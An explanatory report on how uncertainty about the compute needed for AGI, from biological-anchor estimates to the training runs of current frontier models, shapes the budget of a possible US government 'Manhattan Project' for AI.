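# How uncertainty about AGI compute requirements drives national program budgets

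## What has to be budgeted, and in what units

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the whole range of human mental work, rather than one task such as chess or translation. Private companies are trying to build it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposed that the US government fund a program to build it first. Such a program would pay for researchers, buildings, electricity and security, but its main input would be computation, and nobody knows how much computation AGI requires.

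Suppose a government knows its program's staffing, its chips and the hourly price of using them, but not how much compute AGI requires. At about $1.60 per billion billion arithmetic operations, the chip time for the final training run costs $1.6 billion if AGI takes 1e27 operations (1e27 means a 1 followed by 27 zeros). It costs $16 billion at 1e28, $160 billion at 1e29 and $1.6 trillion at 1e30. Serious estimates cover that whole thousandfold range, and some go well past it.

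*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, puts spending in the Manhattan Project's peak year at 0.4% of US GDP, or about $122 billion today, and in the Apollo program's peak year at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. The cheapest of the four runs costs around 1% of the Manhattan Project figure, which a mid-sized country could afford, and the most expensive costs more than six times the Apollo figure. These sums cover only the final run. The program's total research compute also includes experiments, failed runs and the production of synthetic training data.

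### What a training run uses up

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The parameters start out useless and are improved by training. A computer runs text or other data through the model, compares the model's predictions with what came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The whole process is called a training run. Developers divide it into pre-training, in which the model learns broad patterns from an enormous body of data, and post-training, which makes the model more useful and better behaved. Both stages use compute, but some published figures cover only pre-training, so it is worth checking what a figure includes.

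Training a model consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the model's training compute is the total number of them. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for every token, where a token is a word or part of a word. By that rule, training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2e26 FLOP.

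FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is a different thing. It measures the speed of a chip or a data center, and it stands to FLOP as kilometers per hour stand to kilometers. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, peaks at about 1e15 FLOP/s. In a real run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, and Berg and Ho assume a utilisation of 40%, meaning that the run achieves 40% of the peak speed. On those figures 290,000 H100s working for 100 days get through about 1e27 FLOP. To reach 1e30 in the same 100 days takes 290 million of them, or else the original 290,000 chips and some 270 years. (Many writers use "FLOPS" for both the count and the speed. Anyone checking a budget should find out which one the author means before doing anything else with the number.)

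People who work on this count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the quantities have grown so fast. Poleg's *The 50 Words That Explain AI* reports that the largest training runs grew from about 1e18 FLOP in 2010 to nearly 1e27. By Berg and Ho's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2.1e25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 3, the largest they knew of in July 2025, took about 4e26. The bottom of the AGI range is therefore close to what companies already use, while the top is 2,500 times what Grok 3 took.

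Ordinary budgeting instincts work badly on a range this wide. The arithmetic midpoint between 1e27 and 1e30 is about 5e29, which is within a factor of two of the top. Counting by factors of ten, the midpoint is about 3e28, and the bill is near $50 billion. Averaging the four prices above gives about $440 billion, 90% of it from the last case alone. These calculations are all correct, but they answer different questions, and the estimate can be $50 billion or $440 billion if nobody specifies which question the budget is for.

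### Why anyone prices AGI in FLOP

The justification is an empirical pattern known as scaling laws. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide for Congress, defines them as the general pattern that AI systems become more capable with more computing power, more data or larger models. According to Poleg, researchers formalized the pattern around 2020, when they found that certain measures of performance improve smoothly and predictably as all three grow together. A bigger model can store more patterns, more data contains more patterns to learn, and both require more compute.

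The "certain measures" that improve so smoothly are chiefly measures of prediction error, or how far off the model is when it guesses the next token. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts that error by roughly the same proportion, which is another reason to count in tens. A developer can predict fairly well how much lower the error will be after a run of 1e29 FLOP, but much less well whether a model with that error can run a chemistry lab. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of how a US government project might limit its risks, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that a model's abilities can surprise even its developers and that the relationship between training compute and performance is poorly understood.

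The compute requirement for AGI is unknown mainly because deciding how low a model's error must be to match a person is mostly a matter of judgment. The science relating compute to error is decent, but a budget needs both steps. AGI may also require an idea that scaling can't supply, in which case an estimate in FLOP would measure the wrong thing.

### Physical and effective compute

Better methods complicate the count further. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of fewer operations, through better model designs, better data and better training recipes. Effective compute is the unit that takes account of this:

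effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year

If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2024, a run of 1e28 physical FLOP amounts to 1e29 FLOP of effective compute by 2024 standards. A run that requires 1e29 FLOP with 2024 methods would cost $160 billion in 2024, but $16 billion once the tenfold gain arrives, even if chips get no cheaper. A compute requirement is therefore incomplete unless it states the amount of compute, the level of AI it is for, and the year whose methods it assumes.

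Both physical and effective compute are used in practice. Hastings-Woodhouse considers effective compute the better proxy for capability, and describes how the leading companies schedule their safety tests by it: OpenAI at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. The US government used physical compute in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP until the order was reversed in January 2025. Regulators can count physical operations and accountants can find them on an invoice, but measuring effective compute requires an estimate of how much algorithms have improved, and people disagree about that. A program pays for physical compute in order to get effective compute, and the amount of effective compute it gets per physical operation changes while the data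 center is still under construction.

### Which AGI?

"AGI" has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition can change the budget as much as any technical assumption. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), for example, sets two bars in one sentence. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A program could match people in general and still need several factors of ten more compute to beat the best person alive at everything.

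At least three kinds of definition are in circulation.

**Automating AI research.** On this view, the threshold is AI that can do the work of the people who build AI. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* treats automated AI research and development as reason enough for Congress to act. This target is probably the cheapest to reach because the work is largely programming and running experiments on computers, where a model gets quick feedback on whether something worked.

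**Matching experts at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks.** Hastings-Woodhouse uses a definition of this family, AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. Here the requirement is whatever the hardest area takes:

requirement for all tasks = the largest of the requirements for each task

AI research is one of the tasks, so with the same methods this target cannot cost less than the first. The word "nearly" may save a program a great deal of money, because the program can drop the few hardest tasks, which set the maximum cost.

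**Transforming the economy.** The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from a Washington think tank, places AGI in a series with the machine age, electrification and digitization. An economic definition like this is harder to rank against the others, because a merely competent system might transform an economy if it ran in hundreds of millions of cheap copies, while a brilliant one might not if each copy were too expensive to run widely. Under this definition, the budget would have to cover compute for using the model as well as for training it.

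Suppose, for illustration, that automating AI research takes 1e28 FLOP and automating the hardest human skill takes 1e30. The training run would then cost the government $16 billion or $1.6 trillion, depending on which of these the program's founding statute defines as AGI. Even if the government wants the broader capability, it might not have to spend $1.6 trillion, because automated researchers could find methods that need less than 1e30 FLOP. This is an argument for automating AI research first, although it depends on how fast automated researchers would improve the methods, which is also uncertain.

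The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo treats AGI as arriving in levels rather than at a single threshold, with the next level due in 2025 and "virtuoso" levels to follow. This helps with budgeting because each level can have its own price, but it also makes it easy for a program to declare success at whatever level its money reached.

### What a national program is, and who has proposed one

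Berg and Ho identify three features of a "Manhattan Project for AI": the US government initiates it, it pools the private sector's AI resources, and its spending on compute reaches a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. Hastings-Woodhouse considers tighter control, with a single project directly under the government. The Special Competitive Studies Project prefers several parallel "moonshots" and believes that more than one is affordable because the competition for AGI is not purely about hardware. All three describe a program that a government starts and funds to obtain AGI. For this report, the definition should leave out Berg and Ho's third feature because it sets the size of the budget before anyone has examined the compute requirement.

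The official proposal dates from November 19, 2024. It is the first of ten key recommendations, out of 32 in all, in the USCC report, which the twelve commissioners approved unanimously. They urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. For this program, they wanted the executive branch to have broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", which puts an order at the front of a supplier's queue.

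The recommendation gives no price or compute figure. Instead, it sets the standard that the work should proceed "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted the absence of specific funding plans.

The Commission can only advise, and it has not publicly pressed the idea since. The public text of USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) does not repeat the proposal, though one of the list's 28 items, on advanced technology competition with China, is in a classified annex. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) covers the following year's report, and the AI proposals it mentions concern security reviews for Chinese models and conditions on chip exports. The Commission's glossary of October 2026 has entries for compute and scaling laws but none for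 AGI, the goal of the program it proposed, or FLOP, the unit for pricing that program.

### Three ways to arrive at a sum

A requirement-based budget is the price of the compute that AGI is estimated to need. A competitor-matched budget covers about as much compute as a leading company has or plans to have. A capped budget is a sum fixed in advance, which then determines how much compute the program can buy.

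The Commission's "leadership" standard is closest to competitor-matching, since a country leads only relative to somebody else. Berg and Ho reason from a cap: they take Apollo's peak share of GDP, $244 billion a year for three years, and find that it buys a 100-day run of about 1.2e29 FLOP. (That is several times the price per operation used above, mainly because their money buys the chips outright, and the chips still exist when the run is over.)

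All three budgets remain uncertain, but about different things. In a requirement-based budget, the uncertainty is in the price, where a finance ministry will see it and object. A ministry that caps the final run at $100 billion knows its bill in advance and gets about 6e28 FLOP at $1.60 per billion billion operations, but it doesn't know whether that is sixty times what AGI requires or a sixteenth of it. A government that matches the leading company relies on that company's guess about the requirement, which the company may have made partly for commercial reasons.

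## Estimating the requirement from brains and evolution

The human brain is the only system known to do the whole range of human mental work, so several researchers have tried to estimate the compute requirement for AGI from what brains do. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. TAI, or transformative AI, would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictures AI that could replace workers across much of the economy or do the hardest parts of scientific research, which is close to AGI. A biological anchor is a quantity from nature, such as the number of operations a brain performs in a lifetime, used as the starting point for an estimate. All of her compute estimates assume the algorithms of 2020.

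### From a brain to a training run

Cotra puts 65% of her weight on three anchors that share one formula:

training FLOP = the model's FLOP per second × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons

A lesson here is one data point, meaning the stretch of experience after which the model gets a usable signal about how well it did. Cotra calls the length of that stretch the effective horizon. It is measured in seconds as a person would experience them, and a fast computer can get through years of such experience in a day.

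She takes the brain's speed to be about 1e15 FLOP/s and multiplies it by ten for the model, to 1e16 FLOP/s, because she expects the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than nature's. The number of lessons the model needs grows with its number of parameters. Based on the networks of the time, she assumes about one parameter for every 30 FLOP/s, or 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses (connections between cells) in the brain. Her central estimate for a model with N parameters is about 1,700 × N^0.8 lessons, which comes to about 6.5e14 here, or about two per parameter.

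The last quantity needed is the length of a lesson, meaning how long a model must act before it gets feedback. A lesson can last about a second for a model that predicts the next word, while a model learning to run a company might get feedback on a decision only after a year. Cotra treats anything from one second to several years as plausible, and calls this her biggest source of uncertainty. She splits the range into short horizons (up to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds), medium horizons (up to 12 days, with a median of about nine hours) and long horizons (up to 32 years, with a median of about a year).

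With the 32-second median, the product is 1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14, or about 2e32 FLOP. Cotra uses a full probability distribution for each input instead of a single central value, and gets a median of about 1e31 FLOP for short horizons. Her medians for medium and long horizons are about 3e34 and 1e38 FLOP. All three are for the same brain-sized model, and the ten-millionfold spread comes entirely from the difference in horizon length.

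AI models learn badly compared with people, who pick up new skills from very little experience. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was still less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra guesses that natural selection produced people's ability to learn quickly over many generations, each lasting months or years, because a faster learner's advantage took that long to show. Training a model to learn as quickly as a person might therefore take lessons that also last months or years.

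Developers, however, have several ways to shorten the wait for feedback. A human rater can immediately reward an action whose benefits will only appear a year later, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-range skills may also matter less than they seem. OpenAI's bot for the video game DOTA beat strong players in 20-minute games with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

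A real model would learn skills of many lengths at once, and Cotra shows that the effective horizon depends heavily on the mix. Suppose a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the horizon is 4.4 years and the training run takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody had measured that share, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done so in advance.

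### One lifetime and all of evolution

Two other anchors skip the formula and count operations directly. For a human lifetime, Cotra multiplies the brain's speed by the time a person takes to reach full productivity, about 32 years:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

At $1.60 per billion billion operations, this costs $1.6 million. GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute. Cotra thinks the raw figure is too low, because evolution builds a good deal into babies before birth and AI models already need far more data than anyone meets in a lifetime. She raises the estimate by a factor of about 1,000, to 1e27 FLOP. She then discounts the lowest values, reasoning that a company would already have built transformative AI if it were that cheap, and ends with a median of about 1e28 FLOP.

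The evolution anchor covers every animal brain since the first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. Most of the animals were tiny. Cotra takes the nematode, a small worm, as the typical ancestor, with about 1e21 of them alive at any moment and 1e4 FLOP/s in each:

1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

(Seven billion human brains at 1e15 FLOP/s come to 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms.) The simulation would cost more than a billion years of the world's economic output. The cost could be even higher, since this estimate leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment. It could also be much lower, because evolution was inefficient. Population sizes depended on the food supply, and luck often decided which animals survived.

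Cotra's sixth anchor sets the number of parameters that must learn from long training examples equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, 750 million. Its median estimate is about 3e33 FLOP. She is skeptical of this anchor but gives it 10% weight, because she takes the genome as a hint that there may be fairly little to learn over such long periods.

### How fast is a brain?

Cotra's figure of 1e15 FLOP/s draws on work by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who summarized it in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He was looking for an amount that would be enough, not the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks suffice for a bridge but not how few would do.

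The method Carlsmith trusts most is to count signals between neurons. A brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He also allows up to a million FLOP/s for computing whether each neuron fires, which adds at most another 1e17 FLOP/s across 1e11 neurons.

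Carlsmith checked the result against parts of the brain whose work computers can imitate, which showed how uncertain these numbers are. An old estimate for the retina, based on detecting edges and motion, is 1e9 calculations per second. Newer estimates, based on neural networks that predict how real retinal cells fire, are 1e13 to 1e14. Scaled up to the whole brain, the old estimate gives 1e12 to 1e15 and the newer ones give 1e16 to 1e20. He concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 1e21 is less than 10%.

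Some AI safety researchers argue that 1e14 FLOP/s is more than AGI would need. They use the low end of the signal counts and allow one FLOP per signal. They also argue that an AI doesn't have to imitate neurons, so a program that carried out the brain's learning procedure directly could skip most of the biology. This estimate assumes that someone has found that procedure and spent a few years refining it. Critics reply that today's chips handle the brain's sparse wiring poorly, which could raise the practical figure to around 1e17, and that learning may take far more computation at each synapse than passing signals does.

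Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. They add about three orders of magnitude because a real neuron is more complicated than an artificial one, since researchers in one experiment needed a network of about 1,000 artificial units to reproduce a single neuron's behavior. They add two more because a neuron computes whether to fire perhaps 100 times a second, not only when it does fire.

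Both additions are weaker than they look. The network in the experiment shows how much computation is enough to copy a neuron, but the useful part of the neuron's work may be much simpler. Carlsmith knew of the experiment and treated it as a reason the answer might be as high as 1e21, but did not adopt that figure as his best guess. His estimate also includes a separate amount for firing decisions, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are partly double-counting. The underlying disagreement is over how much of a cell's activity an AI would have to reproduce, which neuroscience hasn't settled. Carlsmith and those who say 1e14 differ on the same question.

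This dispute can make a training budget even more uncertain than the estimate for the brain. In Cotra's formula, a model that does more computation per second also has more parameters and needs more training data, so each tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's speed raises training compute nearly a hundredfold. The seven orders of magnitude between 1e14 and 1e21 therefore become about thirteen in training compute. Under the lifetime anchor they remain seven, because the length of a life doesn't depend on the brain's speed.

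Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the lifetime anchor. They think Cotra overstates how much data AGI would need, since people manage with thirty years of experience. At 1e21 FLOP/s, thirty years comes to about 1e30 FLOP. They also correct an estimate for a human-scale model by the chip company Cerebras, from about 8e26 FLOP to 8e34. Their combined range of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP would cost $700 billion to $70 quadrillion at their prices. The low end is below the $1.6 trillion that the $1.60 rate gives, mainly because they assume that chips do more useful work per hour. Their range overlaps with Cotra's, but they assume a much faster brain and much less experience. Each side thinks the other has one of the two main inputs badly wrong, so the overlap is weak evidence that either total is right.

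### What later models took from the anchors

Other forecasters have reused Cotra's distribution in their own models. Tom Davidson did so in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on takeoff speeds, or how quickly AI might go from doing some mental work to doing all of it. His median requirement for AGI is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to do a fifth of all mental tasks, weighted by their economic value, would need 1e32 FLOP, a ten-thousandth as much. He thinks the gap could be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude, so a government that would settle for a partial result can't be sure how much money it would save.

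Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI investment and economic growth reinforce each other. Its method of converting compute into automated tasks also draws on Cotra's work. Users can set the compute requirement for full automation. The central value is reportedly about 1e36.5 FLOP of effective compute, within a range of 1e33 to 1e41. An optional setting lets the simulated investors revise their beliefs about the requirement as results come in.

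Another distribution, from 2023, centers on about 1e32 FLOP with that year's algorithms and has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If it is roughly normal on a log scale, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 1e29 and 1e35 FLOP. It was derived by shifting a distribution meant as an upper bound down by a few orders of magnitude.

Davidson's model (1e36) and GATE (1e36.5) both build on Cotra, so a budget office should count their similar estimates as closer to one finding than two.

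Cotra's 2020 forecast for transformative AI centered on the early 2050s. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved the median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She cited faster progress than she had expected, a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and the possibility that training on short horizons would be enough. The last reason bears most directly on a budget, because in her 2020 figures the move from medium to short horizons lowers the median compute requirement from 3e34 to 1e31 FLOP, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

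### Converting 2020 FLOP into today's

It is easy to set Davidson's 1e36 beside the range of 1e27 to 1e30 and conclude that somebody must be wildly wrong. Part of the difference is only a difference in units. Davidson's figure is in 2020 algorithms, and a program that starts now would use the algorithms of 2026. Rearranging the formula for effective compute gives the conversion:

physical FLOP today = FLOP in the reference year's algorithms ÷ (yearly gain in efficiency)^(years since then)

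The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is the hard part to estimate. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's figures, which draw on data from 2020 to 2025, put the gain at about 3 times a year, as the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classification programs, and wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model. Over six years, efficiency grows by a factor of about 5 at 1.3 times a year and by a factor of 729 at 3 times a year.

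The table applies the factor of 729 to all six anchors and prices the final run at the same $1.60 rate. Cotra gave the remaining 10% weight to the possibility that the requirement is higher than any of the six.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Physical FLOP, 2026 algorithms | Price of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | 1.4e25 | $22 million |
| Short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 1.4e28 | $22 billion |
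| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 4e30 | $6.6 trillion |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 4e31 | $66 trillion |
| Long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 1.4e35 | $220 quadrillion |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | 1.4e38 | $220 quintillion |

A requirement of 1e33 FLOP in 2020 algorithms becomes 1.4e30 today. Better algorithms have brought it from three orders of magnitude above the 1e27 to 1e30 range to just above the top, which is still three orders of magnitude above the bottom. Davidson's 1e36 becomes 1.4e33, which would cost about $2.2 quadrillion. The same improvement has closed slightly less than half of its gap to the top of the range, leaving 3.1 orders of magnitude. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, they would close the rest in another six or seven years, even without cheaper chips. If they had improved only by a factor of 1.3 a year since 2020, the 1e36 would still be about 2e35 today.

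The distribution centered on 1e32 FLOP needs a smaller correction because it assumes 2023 algorithms. Three years of threefold annual improvement in algorithms lower the requirement by a factor of 27, so the center is about 4e30 FLOP today. With 2020 algorithms, it would be about 3e33 FLOP. That is about 2.6 orders of magnitude below Davidson's median, although the published figures are four orders of magnitude apart.

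The conversion should divide only by the growth that comes from better algorithms. Alexander also reports that effective compute has been growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, but a factor of about 3.6 of that comes from more physical compute, which developers get through higher spending, cheaper chips and longer runs. The government's budget is supposed to pay for the physical compute, so dividing by 10.7 would make the program look much too cheap.

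The factor of 729 is also somewhat doubtful. Alexander notes that measured progress differs by about a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and hard ones. *GATE* lists as a limitation that effective compute reduces all algorithmic progress to one number, when the gains may vary with the scale of the run. Nobody has trained a brain-sized model on year-long lessons, so nobody knows whether the past six years of improvements would cut the compute for that run by a factor of 729. The conversion is easier to believe for the short-horizon anchor, which most resembles how companies train models.

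Running the calculation in reverse tests the cheapest anchor. After five years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, Grok 3's training run in early 2025 was equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, and Grok 3 wasn't AGI. A government can therefore give little weight to the $22 million in the first row, unless it believes that companies have had enough compute but have been training their models the wrong way.

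### Whether the comparison means anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach, arguing that evolution and machine learning use computation so differently that the amount used by one is little guide to the amount needed by the other. In evolution, random changes to genomes are kept or lost as animals live or die, while a training run calculates which way to adjust each parameter and adjusts all of them at once.

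Cotra's own report gives an example of the mismatch. AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. All the animals on Earth together perform that many operations in less than a second, so if operations in training and evolution were interchangeable, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish.

Yudkowsky also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. By 1920 engineers could build an airplane, which they could not have done at any price in 1900, and it would be odd to call that change a steady gain in efficiency. According to Alexander, no such paradigm change had occurred in AI by 2026. AI had improved mostly through more compute and measurable gains in algorithms, much as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive sooner than her model implied, and the evidence has supported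 that prediction. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Defenders usually argue that the anchors were meant to bound the answer, not pinpoint it. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about Cotra's report on his blog Cold Takes, concedes that her framework "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and that they almost certainly won't. But if brute force would work with some amount of compute, a better method should need less. By this reasoning, AlphaStar supports Cotra's case, because it suggests that evolution is a very wasteful way to produce a skill and that engineers can do far better.

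Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) estimates that a model would need 2e12 to 2e16 parameters to match the brain. This rests on a deliberately conservative assumption that the brain is as good as its size allows at every task it can do in a second. Dewey also estimates that training runs costing $1 billion to $100 billion could reach 1e28 to 1e34 FLOP over the following 20 to 50 years as chips became cheaper. From these estimates, he concludes that a project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo would have a reasonable chance of matching people on all but the hardest tasks to train.

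The evolution anchor is an upper bound only if a search that large would find an AGI. Lin points out in *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible AI designs that both contains an AGI and can be searched efficiently. Evolution had such a set, the genomes that grow into animals, but a government with 1e41 FLOP would still have to invent its own. Cotra allows for this kind of failure by assigning a 10% probability to requirements above the evolution anchor, and says she could see someone defending 25%.

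Even if the bound holds, most of it is useless to a finance ministry, which can't plan around a ceiling of $220 quintillion. Only the short-horizon anchor gives a ceiling that a large country could pay, about $22 billion for the final run with today's algorithms. Cotra gave that anchor a one in five chance in 2020, and the case for it has become stronger since. Models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now do many tasks that take a person hours, as we would expect if skills learned from short lessons carry over to long tasks. Alexander considers the anchor ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a lesson in training, and a model that learns from short lessons can still do long tasks.

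## Estimating the requirement from existing AI systems

The short-horizon anchor comes to about 1.4e28 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, roughly ten times what the largest models of 2026 probably took to train. A budget office can therefore also start from the models that companies have already built and estimate how much more compute AGI would require. That starting point is itself uncertain, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used for training.

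### What the largest models took

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. That figure is an inference. Epoch AI began with what was known about Grok 3, made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up since, and arrived at 246 million hours of H100 time and a cost of $490 million. It calls the company statements behind the estimate "often vague". (At $1.60 per billion billion operations the run would cost $800 million. Epoch assumes cheaper chip hours and more useful work in each.)

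Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of the leading 2026 models from hardware. By late 2025, a leading company could probably devote about 200,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to one run. Three months at 40% utilisation would then give 1.3e27 FLOP of pre-training if the chips use an 8-bit number format, or about 6e26 if they use a 16-bit one. The 8-bit format is less precise but twice as fast as the 16-bit format, which is the basis for the usual H100 figure of 1e15 FLOP/s. Applying the same method to the data centers that companies are expected to have gives about 6e27 FLOP for a 2027 model and 2e28 for a 2028 model.

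Companies mostly disclose information that is only indirectly related to FLOP. SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, stated in a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, but the quoted passage doesn't give the amount of compute. OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That capacity limits OpenAI's total computing but doesn't show how much went into any one model.

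The Colossus 2 data center gives a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026 and reported that SpaceX's AI division, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor shared the site. By November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the capacity at 1.5 million, more than that of any other known data center. A single developer using the whole site for 100 days at 40% utilisation could do about 5e27 FLOP. Anything much bigger would take several sites or a longer run.

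The Chinese company DeepSeek discloses more about its training. *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report* (2026) states that the V4 Pro model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 9e24 FLOP, less than half of what GPT-4 took.

Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6e25 FLOP. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a database, but a budget office shouldn't use those entries to estimate how much capability a given amount of compute produces, because the compute figures were themselves derived from capability.

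### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Even an exact count of a model's training compute would predict its capabilities less well than it used to. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at about 2e27 FLOP. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, and was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

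Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to changes in post-training. Until recently, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they learned to train "reasoning models", largely through reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to good answers. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and cost far less. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, and the new techniques could match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

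OpenAI could in principle have applied these post-training techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5. But under pressure from competitors, it didn't have time for the additional experiments and high-quality training problems this would have required, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

Scaling this kind of post-training took little compute only while it was a small share of the total. By one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could scale it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much additional compute as tripling pre-training. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

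GPT-5 was still expensive to develop, despite its smaller final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, including experiments, in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. A government that tracked only final runs would have concluded that progress was getting cheaper in a year when this spending nearly doubled. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on why companies experiment before the big run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing." Grok 4 may illustrate the risk of scaling up without the right algorithms. It was trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models, and some suspect that xAI's methods lagged behind.

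Total research compute may therefore be the better measure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025 with its models' time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model completes half the time. Both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. In the paper's theoretical model, growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so a slowdown in compute growth would slow capabilities too. This suggests a link, but any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same seven years will look related, and OpenAI's researchers were also improving their methods throughout.

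Some of the compute that produces a result is now used after training, when a model works on a problem for longer or tries it many times and keeps the best attempt. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI treats this as a separate direction of growth. Compute used before deployment goes toward a bigger model and more data, while reinforcement learning and long periods of work at run time belong to the other category. A program could therefore reach a given level of ability early, with a modest training run and a very high cost per task, or later, with a larger run and a lower cost per task. An estimate of the compute requirement for AGI is of little use unless it specifies how much each hour of the system's work may cost.

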